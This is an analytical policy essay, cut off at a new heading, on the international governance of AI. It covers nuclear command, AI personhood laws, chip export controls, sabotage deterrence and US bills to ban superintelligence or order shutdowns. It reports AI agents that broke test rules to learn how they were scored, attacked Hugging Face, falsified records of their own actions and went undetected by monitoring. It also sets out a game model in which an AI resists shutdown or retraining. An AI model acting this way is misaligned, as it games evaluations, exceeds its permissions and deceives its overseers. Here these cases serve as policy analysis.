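On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urged the nuclear powers to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. Mexico proposed the text, which passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

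No nuclear-armed state voted in favour of the resolution. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, lists the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea among the opponents, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. France, Britain and the United States had already promised much of what the resolution asked for. They repeated that promise in a joint *Explanation of vote* (2025), but objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. Russia thought it premature to discuss the matter at the UN before the nuclear powers had done so among themselves.

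The Western objection is hard to accept as the real reason for voting no. The resolution does mention benefits, although mainly for verifying disarmament, and Japan had a similar worry about balance but only abstained. RSIS offers a better explanation, that nuclear powers want to stop even non-binding texts from creating expectations about their arsenals. The American vote on a broader resolution about military AI is consistent with this explanation. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the US delegation warning against a "global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology.

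Some supporters also criticized the text. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, Egypt regrets that Mexico made the draft much less ambitious to win over nuclear powers that then did not support it. Switzerland, which also voted yes, said the text did not address what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons. This criticism is fair because the Assembly demanded "control and oversight" without defining either, so a government could claim to comply whether a general reads the raw sensor data or only approves a summary.

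A year later the disagreement was much the same. India told the UN in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). On 4 December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control of all such weapons, at a conference that every nuclear-armed state boycotted (WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*). The nuclear-armed states say they accept human control, but the Arms Control Association finds no active talks among them on how to implement or enforce it.

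### AI that only advises

AI will most likely be used in nuclear command to analyse data, which most of these promises permit. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helps to analyse and interpret vast amounts of data. Daryl Kimball quotes the remark in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) and argues that the speed AI makes possible may weaken human oversight of key decisions and of the plans behind them. The commander did not say whether the data analysis extends to warning of an attack.

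RSIS warns that an AI system that does well in simulations may fail in a crisis, because there is little real data on nuclear attacks to train or test it on. It adds that an enemy could corrupt the training data so that the system ignores a particular threat, and that an officer under pressure may trust a machine's recommendation because it looks more objective than a colleague's opinion.

In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported several American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. He had reason to doubt the system because it was new and an attack with so few missiles made little sense to him. People often cite the case as proof that keeping a human in the loop works, but an officer who still counts as being in the loop would have less reason to doubt an AI that has given correct answers for ten years.

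AI advice could also make war less likely. A system that recognises a false alarm sooner gives a president more time, and Switzerland told the committee that the resolution should have included more about such uses. Nobody outside the military can tell which effect is larger, since the nuclear powers publish almost nothing about these systems. A rule that specifies what the human has to see might therefore be more useful than one that requires "human control". The United States, for instance, has long confirmed warnings with two independent kinds of sensor. A government could require that people interpret the data from at least one of them without AI, and its own inspectors could check whether they did.

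### Personhood, property and company office

A legal person can own things, make contracts and go to court. Companies are legal persons, so a legislature could in principle create a similar status for AI systems. Idaho ruled this out in 2022 with a one-sentence statute that denies personhood to AI, environmental elements, animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota wrote a similar exclusion into its definition of "person" in 2023. Utah's 2024 law has a longer list of exclusions that includes bodies of water, plants, weather and astronomical objects.

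None of the three laws gives national security as its reason. The other things listed with AI suggest that the legislators were thinking mainly of the movement to give rivers and animals rights, which in Utah had campaigned for the Great Salt Lake, and that AI was an addition.

As introduced in September 2025, Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare AI systems non-sentient, deny them personhood, and bar them from marrying, owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. It would also hold people responsible for harm that their AI systems cause. Legislators in Missouri have proposed a similar "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act". The bills are meant to keep a firm from blaming its software and leaving the victim with a defendant that has no money. That is a good reason to keep liability with people, but legislators can do so without deciding whether a machine can be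 sentient, a question that a vote cannot settle.

These laws change little for now. AI systems already could not own houses in Idaho before 2022. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, already requires every director to be a natural person, and American courts have refused to recognise AI systems as inventors or authors under existing patent and copyright law. The bans mainly stop a future judge or agency from changing the legal status of AI systems without the legislature.

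Laws that only deny personhood to AI may also miss an easier route to legal power. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up a limited liability company, bind it by contract to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw as its last member. The company would be the legal person, and the program would run it. Courts might well refuse to allow this, but such laws would not prevent it, whereas Ohio's ban on AI in management roles probably would.

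A few governments have moved slightly the other way. Wyoming passed a law in 2021 that let blockchain-based organisations register as companies and describe themselves as algorithmically managed, though legislators intended it for cryptocurrency projects rather than AI agents. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement. The formal decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a human still legally held the office.

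Legislators mostly haven't defended the bans on security grounds, but they could. An AI system that escaped its operators' control would be more dangerous with a bank account, because it could rent computing power and hire people without stealing anything. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think the opposite, that denying AI systems such rights makes them more dangerous.

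### Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Salib and Goldstein consider future systems that can plan and whose aims differ from ours. Current law treats such a system as property. Its owner may switch it off or retrain it to have different aims, and it can't own anything or enforce a promise. It therefore has no lawful way to pursue its aims and gains nothing by obeying the law. Their argument does not depend on whether the system is conscious or deserves rights.

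They model the situation as a game in which each side either leaves the other alone or attacks. For humans, attacking means shutting the system down or retraining it. For the AI, it means taking away people's power to do so. The payoffs have the following order:

| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans leave the AI alone | second best for both | worst for humans, best for the AI |
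| Humans attack | best for humans, worst for the AI | third best for both |

If the AI expects humans to leave it alone, attacking gets it its best outcome instead of its second best. If it expects humans to attack, attacking gets it its third-best outcome instead of its worst. So it does better by attacking whatever humans do, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both sides attack and end up with their third-best outcome, although both would have preferred peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

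Salib and Goldstein argue that a law against harming AI systems would not be enough, because humans would gain nothing from keeping it and the AI would have little reason to trust it. They propose giving AI systems rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damage, which would let them trade with humans. A system might run a laboratory for a year in return for computing time to spend on its own projects. If either side attacked the other, it would lose all later deals.

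To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an attack is worth 5 to the attacker in the year it happens, each later year of conflict is worth 1, and a year of leaving each other alone is worth 2. If a side values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, lasting peace is worth 2/(1 − *d*) and an attack is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Peace is the better choice only if *d* is above 0.75. If trade raises the value of a peaceful year to 3, *d* only has to exceed 0.5, so less patient parties can also keep the peace.

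But this calculation assumes that the victim survives to fight back and stop trading. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage could win outright and collect 5 every year, and then no amount of patience would make peace the better choice. Salib and Goldstein's proposal works best while neither side is confident of winning. They reply that even a far more capable system would gain from trade, because its time is limited and it does better to leave humans the tasks where its advantage is smallest. That reasoning is sound for two countries, but less convincing for software that can copy itself and may want the land and electricity people use more than it wants their work.

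Rights could also help an AI system gain influence. A system that may own property can lawfully save indefinitely, buy more hardware, hire lobbyists and pay for political advertising. It might trade peacefully until it was strong enough to attack. Or it might never attack and come to own most of what matters, which would resemble the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A legislature could limit this by capping what an AI may own or by banning it from political spending. However, every such limit makes peace worth less to the AI, which weakens the incentive that the rights are supposed to create.

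The July break-in at Hugging Face gives the proposal little support so far. OpenAI's agents broke the rules to find out how a test was scored, and it is hard to see how owning property would have helped them do that. A way to report that an exercise was impossible might have helped more. The case for contract rights would be stronger for systems with lasting aims of their own, so it depends on whether developers build such systems.

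Until then, denying AI systems property is easier to reverse than granting it. Idaho could repeal its statute in a single session, but it could be very difficult to take assets back from a system that had already spent them on lawyers and hardware. Ease of repeal is also a problem for Salib and Goldstein, because an AI has less reason to rely on rights that the next legislature could abolish.

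## How can one state block another state's AI?

Ohio's legislators can decide what an AI system may own in Ohio, but they have no authority over AI systems in China. A government that fears a foreign AI project has to withhold the chips the project needs or threaten to sabotage it. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. As far as is publicly known, sabotage of AI projects has only been discussed in strategy papers.

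### The fear of a decisive strategic advantage

Some strategists think the first state to build a powerful enough AI system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lasting power to impose its will on everyone else. In the worst case, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls "trampling", the leading state threatens another country's survival.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the claim in 2024. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, built a strategy on it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the AI executive Alexandr Wang. The three co-authors fear an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design better AI systems without human researchers. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into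 one that rivals could not close. The leader could then field new weapons faster than anyone could respond, perhaps including defences that made a rival's nuclear missiles useless.

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, and that governments can't base their security on the assumption that the companies are wrong. That is a fair reason to prepare, but the plans are weak evidence that a recursion would work, since the companies also use them to raise money.

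Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that the leading state could gain a decisive advantage. A country with missiles on submarines and trucks could still destroy several of an attacker's cities. The leading state would have to find or intercept almost all of those missiles without ever being able to rehearse the operation. Patell and Guest call the necessary capabilities speculative and say it is "not at all clear" that a decisive advantage is possible. Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) presents the trio's argument as an example of hype about military AI.

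In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a strategist at the research institute RAND, expects AI to improve in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would give one state absolute power. Mazarr adds that discoveries need validation and that factories take time to build things. This argument is persuasive for missile interceptors, which have to be manufactured by the thousand, but less so for cyberattacks, because software needs no factory.

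A government may act on the fear even if it is mistaken. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, as a sign of American state power, although a private company built it. A government may also fear the project of a rival that means no harm, because the rival could lose control of its own system. Hendrycks and Khoja think even allies would worry about that. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts currently see the competition as gradual and do not expect a sudden strategic defeat.

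### Withholding the chips

Developers train frontier models on many thousands of advanced chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and a single Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the finest circuits. Nearly all of this work depends on some American software or equipment, so the United States can apply its export rules even to chips that never enter the country. A Chinese developer without the best chips can still train a model, but needs more chips, electricity and time.

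The rules set limits on performance, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips that fall just below them.

| Date | Change in the US rules | What Chinese companies could still get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Commerce requires licences, which it normally refuses, for chips that exceed limits on both speed and the rate at which they exchange data | the A800 and H800, which exchange data more slowly |
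| October 2023 | New limits on processing performance, whatever the speed of the links | the H20, slow at calculation but with fast memory |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing; officials never enforce it | the H20 |
| April to August 2025 | Commerce requires licences for the H20, then agrees to grant them for 15 per cent of the revenue | the H20 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review replaces near-automatic refusal for the H200 and similar chips | the H200, in limited numbers |
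| November 2026 | Data centres abroad need a licence to give Chinese companies remote access to large amounts of computing power | smaller amounts of rented computing |

Since 2023 the main measure has been "total processing performance", or TPP. It is roughly how many trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores nearly 16,000 and an H20 less than 2,400, so the decision to sell the H200 was a large concession, even though the chip is two generations behind Nvidia's best.

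President Trump announced that decision in December 2025 after meeting Xi Jinping. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) lists the conditions that Commerce added in January. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number of chips that American customers bought, Chinese buyers had to follow screening procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The chips also had to pass through the United States, where the government collected a 25 per cent tariff.

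Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Nvidia stood to earn billions from being allowed to sell there, but the argument has some force. Washington can later cut off a laboratory that depends on Nvidia's chips, but it loses that power if the laboratory switches to Huawei's.

Two news reports raise doubts about how carefully the Commerce Department vetted Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 chips. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* describes a New York Times investigation, which found that one approved buyer, New Matrix, had an empty building as its registered office and owners with ties to a private equity firm under US restrictions. The newspaper also reported dozens of other questionable approvals. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed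 to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who say that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed staff to approve sales faster.

Few of the chips reached Chinese data centres, largely because Beijing held them up. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The following month China began admitting some, case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) names ByteDance and Tencent as the first recipients and reports that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter, according to Reuters reporting cited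 by Financial Express.

That last figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of the H200 and related chips for the quarter that ended on 25 October. At roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips.

On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200 chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the company gave no reason. Huang, the most vocal advocate of the sales, had lost his post the week before. But The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that, according to Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise, China had already largely refused to accept deliveries.

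### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that can't import a chip can rent time on one in Malaysia. For years, US export controls didn't cover this because the Bureau of Industry and Security treated cloud computing as a service rather than an export.

A bureau rule covering such rentals took effect on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will give a company with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent access to more than 12 million TPP. The limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so a supplier can't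 avoid the rule by not asking questions. Data centres that already provide this much access have 90 days to get a licence.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that 12 million TPP is the full power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, those chips would take about 13 months to perform 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. A company that stays below the limit will therefore struggle to train a frontier model on rented chips, although it could still run a finished one for many customers. It could perhaps also rent from several data centres that are not linked.

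The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the bureau considers the risk of diversion high. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for American-owned buyers in those countries. China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures.

The rule's legal basis is open to challenge for much the same reason as Commerce's June order on Anthropic's models, since both treat remote use as something the export rules can control. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had earlier lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a new law to control remote use. The bureau seems not to have wanted the rule much either. Its announcement, BIS (2026), describes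 the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

### Did the controls slow Chinese developers?

Both sides of this argument cite DeepSeek. Its R1 model shocked American officials and investors in January 2025 because it performed so well for its cost. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) uses it to show that better algorithms can partly make up for fewer chips. However, DeepSeek had trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia had sold legally until October 2023. R1's success is therefore good evidence that the 2022 rule had a loophole, but little evidence about the tighter rules that followed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been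 money but the ban on advanced chips. Liang had some reason to overstate the difficulty, though developers in a race don't usually advertise their weaknesses.

The H200 episode suggests that the shortage continued two years later. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent received approval to buy more than 400,000 of the chips, according to Reuters reporting in Cybernews, and they would be unlikely to have wanted so many if Chinese chips were as good. Beijing still kept most of them out to push companies towards domestic chips. It evidently accepted some delay in exchange for independence, or thought the delay would be small.

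The controls have probably made Chinese AI more expensive and limited how much of it companies can run. How many months they delayed China's leading laboratories is much harder to estimate, because smuggling, stockpiles, legal chip sales and chips rented abroad all weakened the controls while Chinese engineers learned to do more with less computing power. The controls have not stopped Chinese models from staying close to American ones.

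### Threatening sabotage

A government that fears for its survival won't be satisfied with controls that only slow a rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a further step called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang assume that sole control of superintelligence would bring dominance, and that the great powers know this, watch each other's projects and can sabotage them. If so, any state that seeks dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage its project before it succeeds, and may decide not to try.

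The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, however, a state would act first instead of retaliating after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A data centre for frontier training is an easy target because it costs billions of dollars and gives off so much heat that it is hard to build underground.

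The proposed attacks form an escalation ladder, so that a rival can back down between steps. The first step is covert sabotage, such as hacking a training run to spoil it. Open cyberattacks come next, followed by physical strikes on data centres. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds strikes on the energy infrastructure that training needs. The last step is hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. To keep escalation under control, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to explain their ladders to each other, put data centres far from cities and eventually accept inspections. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt also urged the United States to expand its ability to launch cyberattacks.

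#### When would a state strike?

A dangerous AI project gives no signal as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, makes the lack of a clear red line a central objection. Hendrycks suggests drawing the line at a recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do AI research on their own. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt advanced AI development altogether, replies that this is about as late as anyone could react. Companies also hand over research to AI gradually, so there may be no particular week that looks like the moment to attack.

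AI Frontiers adds that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a new algorithm. A government might therefore attack a rival that is only building a national cloud service, or overlook the project that matters. In July 2026 OpenAI's own monitoring took a week to detect that the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a foreign intelligence service would have found the attack harder to detect.

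Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. No rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although Washington has never specified which attack would bring a nuclear response. That is true, but everyone would know if the grid went dark, and doubt about whether anything has happened is a bigger problem than ambiguity about how a government will respond.

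They hope that inspections will remove this doubt. MIRI finds the argument circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to get inspectors in, but a government needs inspectors to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply is that spying and early, limited attacks could get the process started. That could work between governments that want a way out, but otherwise the early attacks would be hard to tell from the start of a war.

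#### Would it work, and what would follow?

Sabotage may not stop a project. Developers save copies of a model throughout training and can go back to one from before the damage. According to MIRI, even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. The essay also describes war games its writer had watched, in which the United States and China slowed each other's projects through sabotage but never halted development. The sample is small, and the players were guessing about effects nobody has measured.

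A state that wants to be sure of stopping a project would have to escalate further. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argued in 2025 that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and they warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that frightened states would consider sabotage even without a written strategy for it, and that it is better for them to discuss the limits beforehand. They add that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to deter, because a rival would have to divert money from research to protection.

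They are right that the temptation exists without the doctrine. But under the doctrine, governments should also build the means of attack and leave their own projects exposed, since a heavily protected data centre might look like a bid for dominance. Mazarr instead wants data centres dispersed, hidden and defended so that a first strike would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also from RAND, likewise rely on resilience to deter conflict.

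### When sabotage pays

Much of this dispute comes down to a few quantities. A government that cared only about expected gains and losses would sabotage a rival's project if

*s* × *d* × *V* > *c* + *e* × *W*

where *s* is the chance that the sabotage works, *d* the chance that the project would otherwise give the rival a decisive advantage, and *V* the value of preventing that. On the other side, *c* is the cost of the operation, *e* the chance that it starts a war, and *W* the cost of the war.

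With the invented values *s* = 0.6, *V* = 1000, *c* = 10, *e* = 0.05 and *W* = 2000, the right-hand side is 110. The left-hand side is 120 if the government puts *d* at 0.2, which makes sabotage worthwhile, but only 60 if it puts *d* at 0.1. The break-even value of *d* is a little over 0.18.

Two analysts with the same satellite photographs could easily disagree by that much. Hendrycks would presumably choose a high number for a project close to recursion, and Mazarr one near zero. No experiment can settle the matter, so peace could depend on which of them the president listens to. RAND has published a mathematical model of an earlier decision, whether to race for advanced AI at all, which also depends on the benefits and risks that states perceive.

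If *d* is 0.2, better defences that reduced *s* from 0.6 to 0.5 would make the attack not worth the risk, which is the argument for resilience. Secrecy makes an attack more attractive. If a covert operation were just as likely to succeed but had only a 2 per cent chance of starting a war, the right-hand side would fall to 50, and sabotage would be worthwhile even at *d* = 0.1. Governments are therefore likely to be tempted by covert sabotage long before they would consider a missile strike.

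### Demonstrating restraint

A leading state could also try to make its rivals less afraid. Patell and Guest, researchers at two AI policy institutes, ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not trample them even if it could. They argue that this would serve the United States' own interests, because a preventive war would be terrible for it even if it won. They claim only that restraint deserves comparison with other strategies, not that it is the best one. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, say that American assurances would give no comfort to a rival such as Russia.

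Promises are easy to make, and two features of AI make them harder to believe. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that a state that has become far more powerful may no longer care about the penalties that restrain it today. The second, the type shift problem, is that the state's intentions may change, perhaps simply because a new president takes office.

A signal of goodwill is credible only if a government that breaks its word would lose more than it gains by doing so. Spending a lot of money on the signal is not enough. If the United States spent a fortune on a gesture of goodwill, rivals would learn nothing about its intentions. A peaceful America might do that to avoid a war, but so might an aggressive one that was waiting for a chance to attack, and the aggressive one would have more to gain from the delay.

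Public promises have this form, since a government that breaks one loses its reputation. But American voters may not punish a president for deceiving Beijing, and a dominant state might not need a reputation abroad. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about escrow, in which the United States would hand over assets and get them back only if it kept its word. The deposit might have to be enormous, because AI-driven growth could make today's fortunes small by comparison. It would also have to be held where a dominant state couldn't seize it.

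The most convincing signal would be to make trampling impossible, for example by building AI systems that can't design such weapons or refuse to. Nobody yet knows how to make a model refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to be sure that the United States had no secret data centre running a different model. Any treaty banning such systems would have the same problem.

In a more modest version, developers would write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how they want their models to behave. Patell and Guest think this could send a useful signal even if Americans could get around it. But it would fit badly with current American policy. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic partly because the company trains its models to refuse some requests, and it could object to a model that declined to help subjugate China for the same reason.

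But reassurance doesn't have to be complete. The calculation above assumes that a rival with a decisive advantage would certainly use it to trample others. If the worried government thought there was only an even chance of that, the left-hand side would drop from 120 to 60 and sabotage would no longer be worthwhile. Patell and Guest argue similarly that a rival that already doubts whether a decisive advantage is possible, or whether the United States will get one, needs only a little more reassurance to hold back. They concede that their measures would probably fail with a rival convinced that the United States would both gain such an advantage and want to use it.

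## Could a law or treaty stop the most powerful systems from being built?

Two states that fear each other's AI projects could agree not to build the most dangerous systems, and then neither would have much reason to sabotage the other. So far such agreements exist only as drafts, such as the treaty text that researchers published in November 2025. In 2026 members of the US Congress introduced one bill to ban superintelligence and another to let the government shut down models that get out of control.

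| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Draft international agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it restricts | building or deploying superintelligence and, for a time, work on other advanced models | running a model after a serious incident | large training runs and research that leads towards superintelligence |
| Which systems | defined by ability; for the pause, training compute of at least 10^25 operations | training compute worth over $100 million, from operators earning at least $500 million a year from such systems | banned above 10^24 operations, monitored above 10^22 |
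| Who decides | a new Department of Artificial Intelligence | the Department of Homeland Security | a council led by the United States and China |
| Penalties | up to 20 years in prison; companies can lose their authorisation and assets | up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | sanctions, visa bans and, if needed, disruption of the project |
| How long it lasts | the ban is permanent; the pause ends when the department has staff and rules | each order responds to one incident | until developers can build superintelligence safely, perhaps decades |

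### A permanent ban and a temporary pause

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

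The bill defines superintelligence in two ways, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A system counts if it outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, or if it could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or leave people powerless.

The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. This clause would probably matter long before the ban on superintelligence. In July, OpenAI's agents worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, so a regulator who read "deceive humans" literally could ban models that companies already use. The new department would have to decide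 how much deception the clause allows.

The pause would begin at once. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that during the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was still unreleased. Read strictly, this would also prevent developers from repairing covered models, so OpenAI, for instance, could not retrain one that had learned to cheat in tests.

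The pause could not end until the department was fully staffed. A president who wanted a longer pause could leave posts empty, and a Congress that refused to fund the department would also prolong the pause, even though it probably disliked it. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public deployment.

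Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the prison terms apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals acting on their own, who break the law recklessly. Others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published before the bill was introduced, compares the 20-year maximum to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But an engineer can usually tell whether he is building a nuclear weapon, and may not be able to tell whether he is building a banned AI system. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, so whether the law survives could depend on how clearly it defines the systems it bans.

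### Which humans, and at which tasks?

The sponsors narrowed their main definition within three weeks. The first wording, in their summary of 3 September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. On the same day, OpenAI released a new model, Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, or AI at roughly the human level. If Brockman was right, the first wording would have banned a model that had just gone on sale.

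The version they introduced counts a system as a superintelligence only if it exceeds human performance in most domains. That is better, but it still doesn't specify which humans the regulator should compare the system with. Suppose a model beats the average adult at 80 tasks out of 100 and the best specialist at 15. It would meet the definition if the regulator compared it with average adults, but fall far short if the regulator compared it with the best specialists.

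The second definition raises a different problem, because nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity. Regulators would have to infer this from smaller tests, such as simulated attacks on computer networks. The answer would also depend on how good the defences were at the time, so the same model might be legal one year and illegal the next.

Both definitions describe what a finished system can do, but a ban on building has to apply before the system is finished. A developer about to start a training run can truthfully say it doesn't know what the model will be able to do. The bill therefore bases its pause on training compute.

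### An order to shut down

The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, is much narrower. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The text dated ten days before introduction would require covered companies to keep the technical ability to stop running a model, cut off its users and shut it down, and to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it.

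Four kinds of event count as covered incidents:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- it conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

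The Secretary of Homeland Security may order the company to take proportionate action, including a shutdown, after determining that one of these has happened. The order takes effect immediately. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider and 60 days to challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit.

The bill would not prevent a company from building anything, and it gives the Secretary no power to act on a forecast. It also would not have covered the jailbreak that led to Commerce's order against Anthropic in June. Lieu and Moran wrote the bill for systems that misbehave, and a model that a user has tricked into helping with hacking isn't pursuing a goal of its own.

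Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill might not have covered the July break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill applies only to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and to systems offered to third parties. The break-in began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

The second of these gaps may be smaller than it looks. The bill applies the third-party and revenue tests to the company, while an AI system counts as "covered technology" based only on the cost of its training compute. OpenAI earns far more than $500 million a year from its products, so the bill could also cover its unreleased models if they cost enough to train. A narrower reading would require the revenue to come from the model itself. That would exempt every new model at first, because the bill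 counts revenue from the previous calendar year. Fable 5, for example, went on sale in June 2026 and so had no revenue in 2025.

The exclusion for testing is harder to get around. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in "a controlled environment", and a government lawyer could argue that the environment stopped being controlled when the agents reached the open internet. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers would rely on that phrase. The sponsors could fix this by adding one sentence that ends the exclusion when a system acts on computers outside the test.

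Even with that sentence, an order would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, because OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm about a week after the attack. The duty to report would have been more useful, since it might have alerted the government to the earlier signs of trouble, provided the company recognised them as incidents.

### A treaty led by Washington and Beijing

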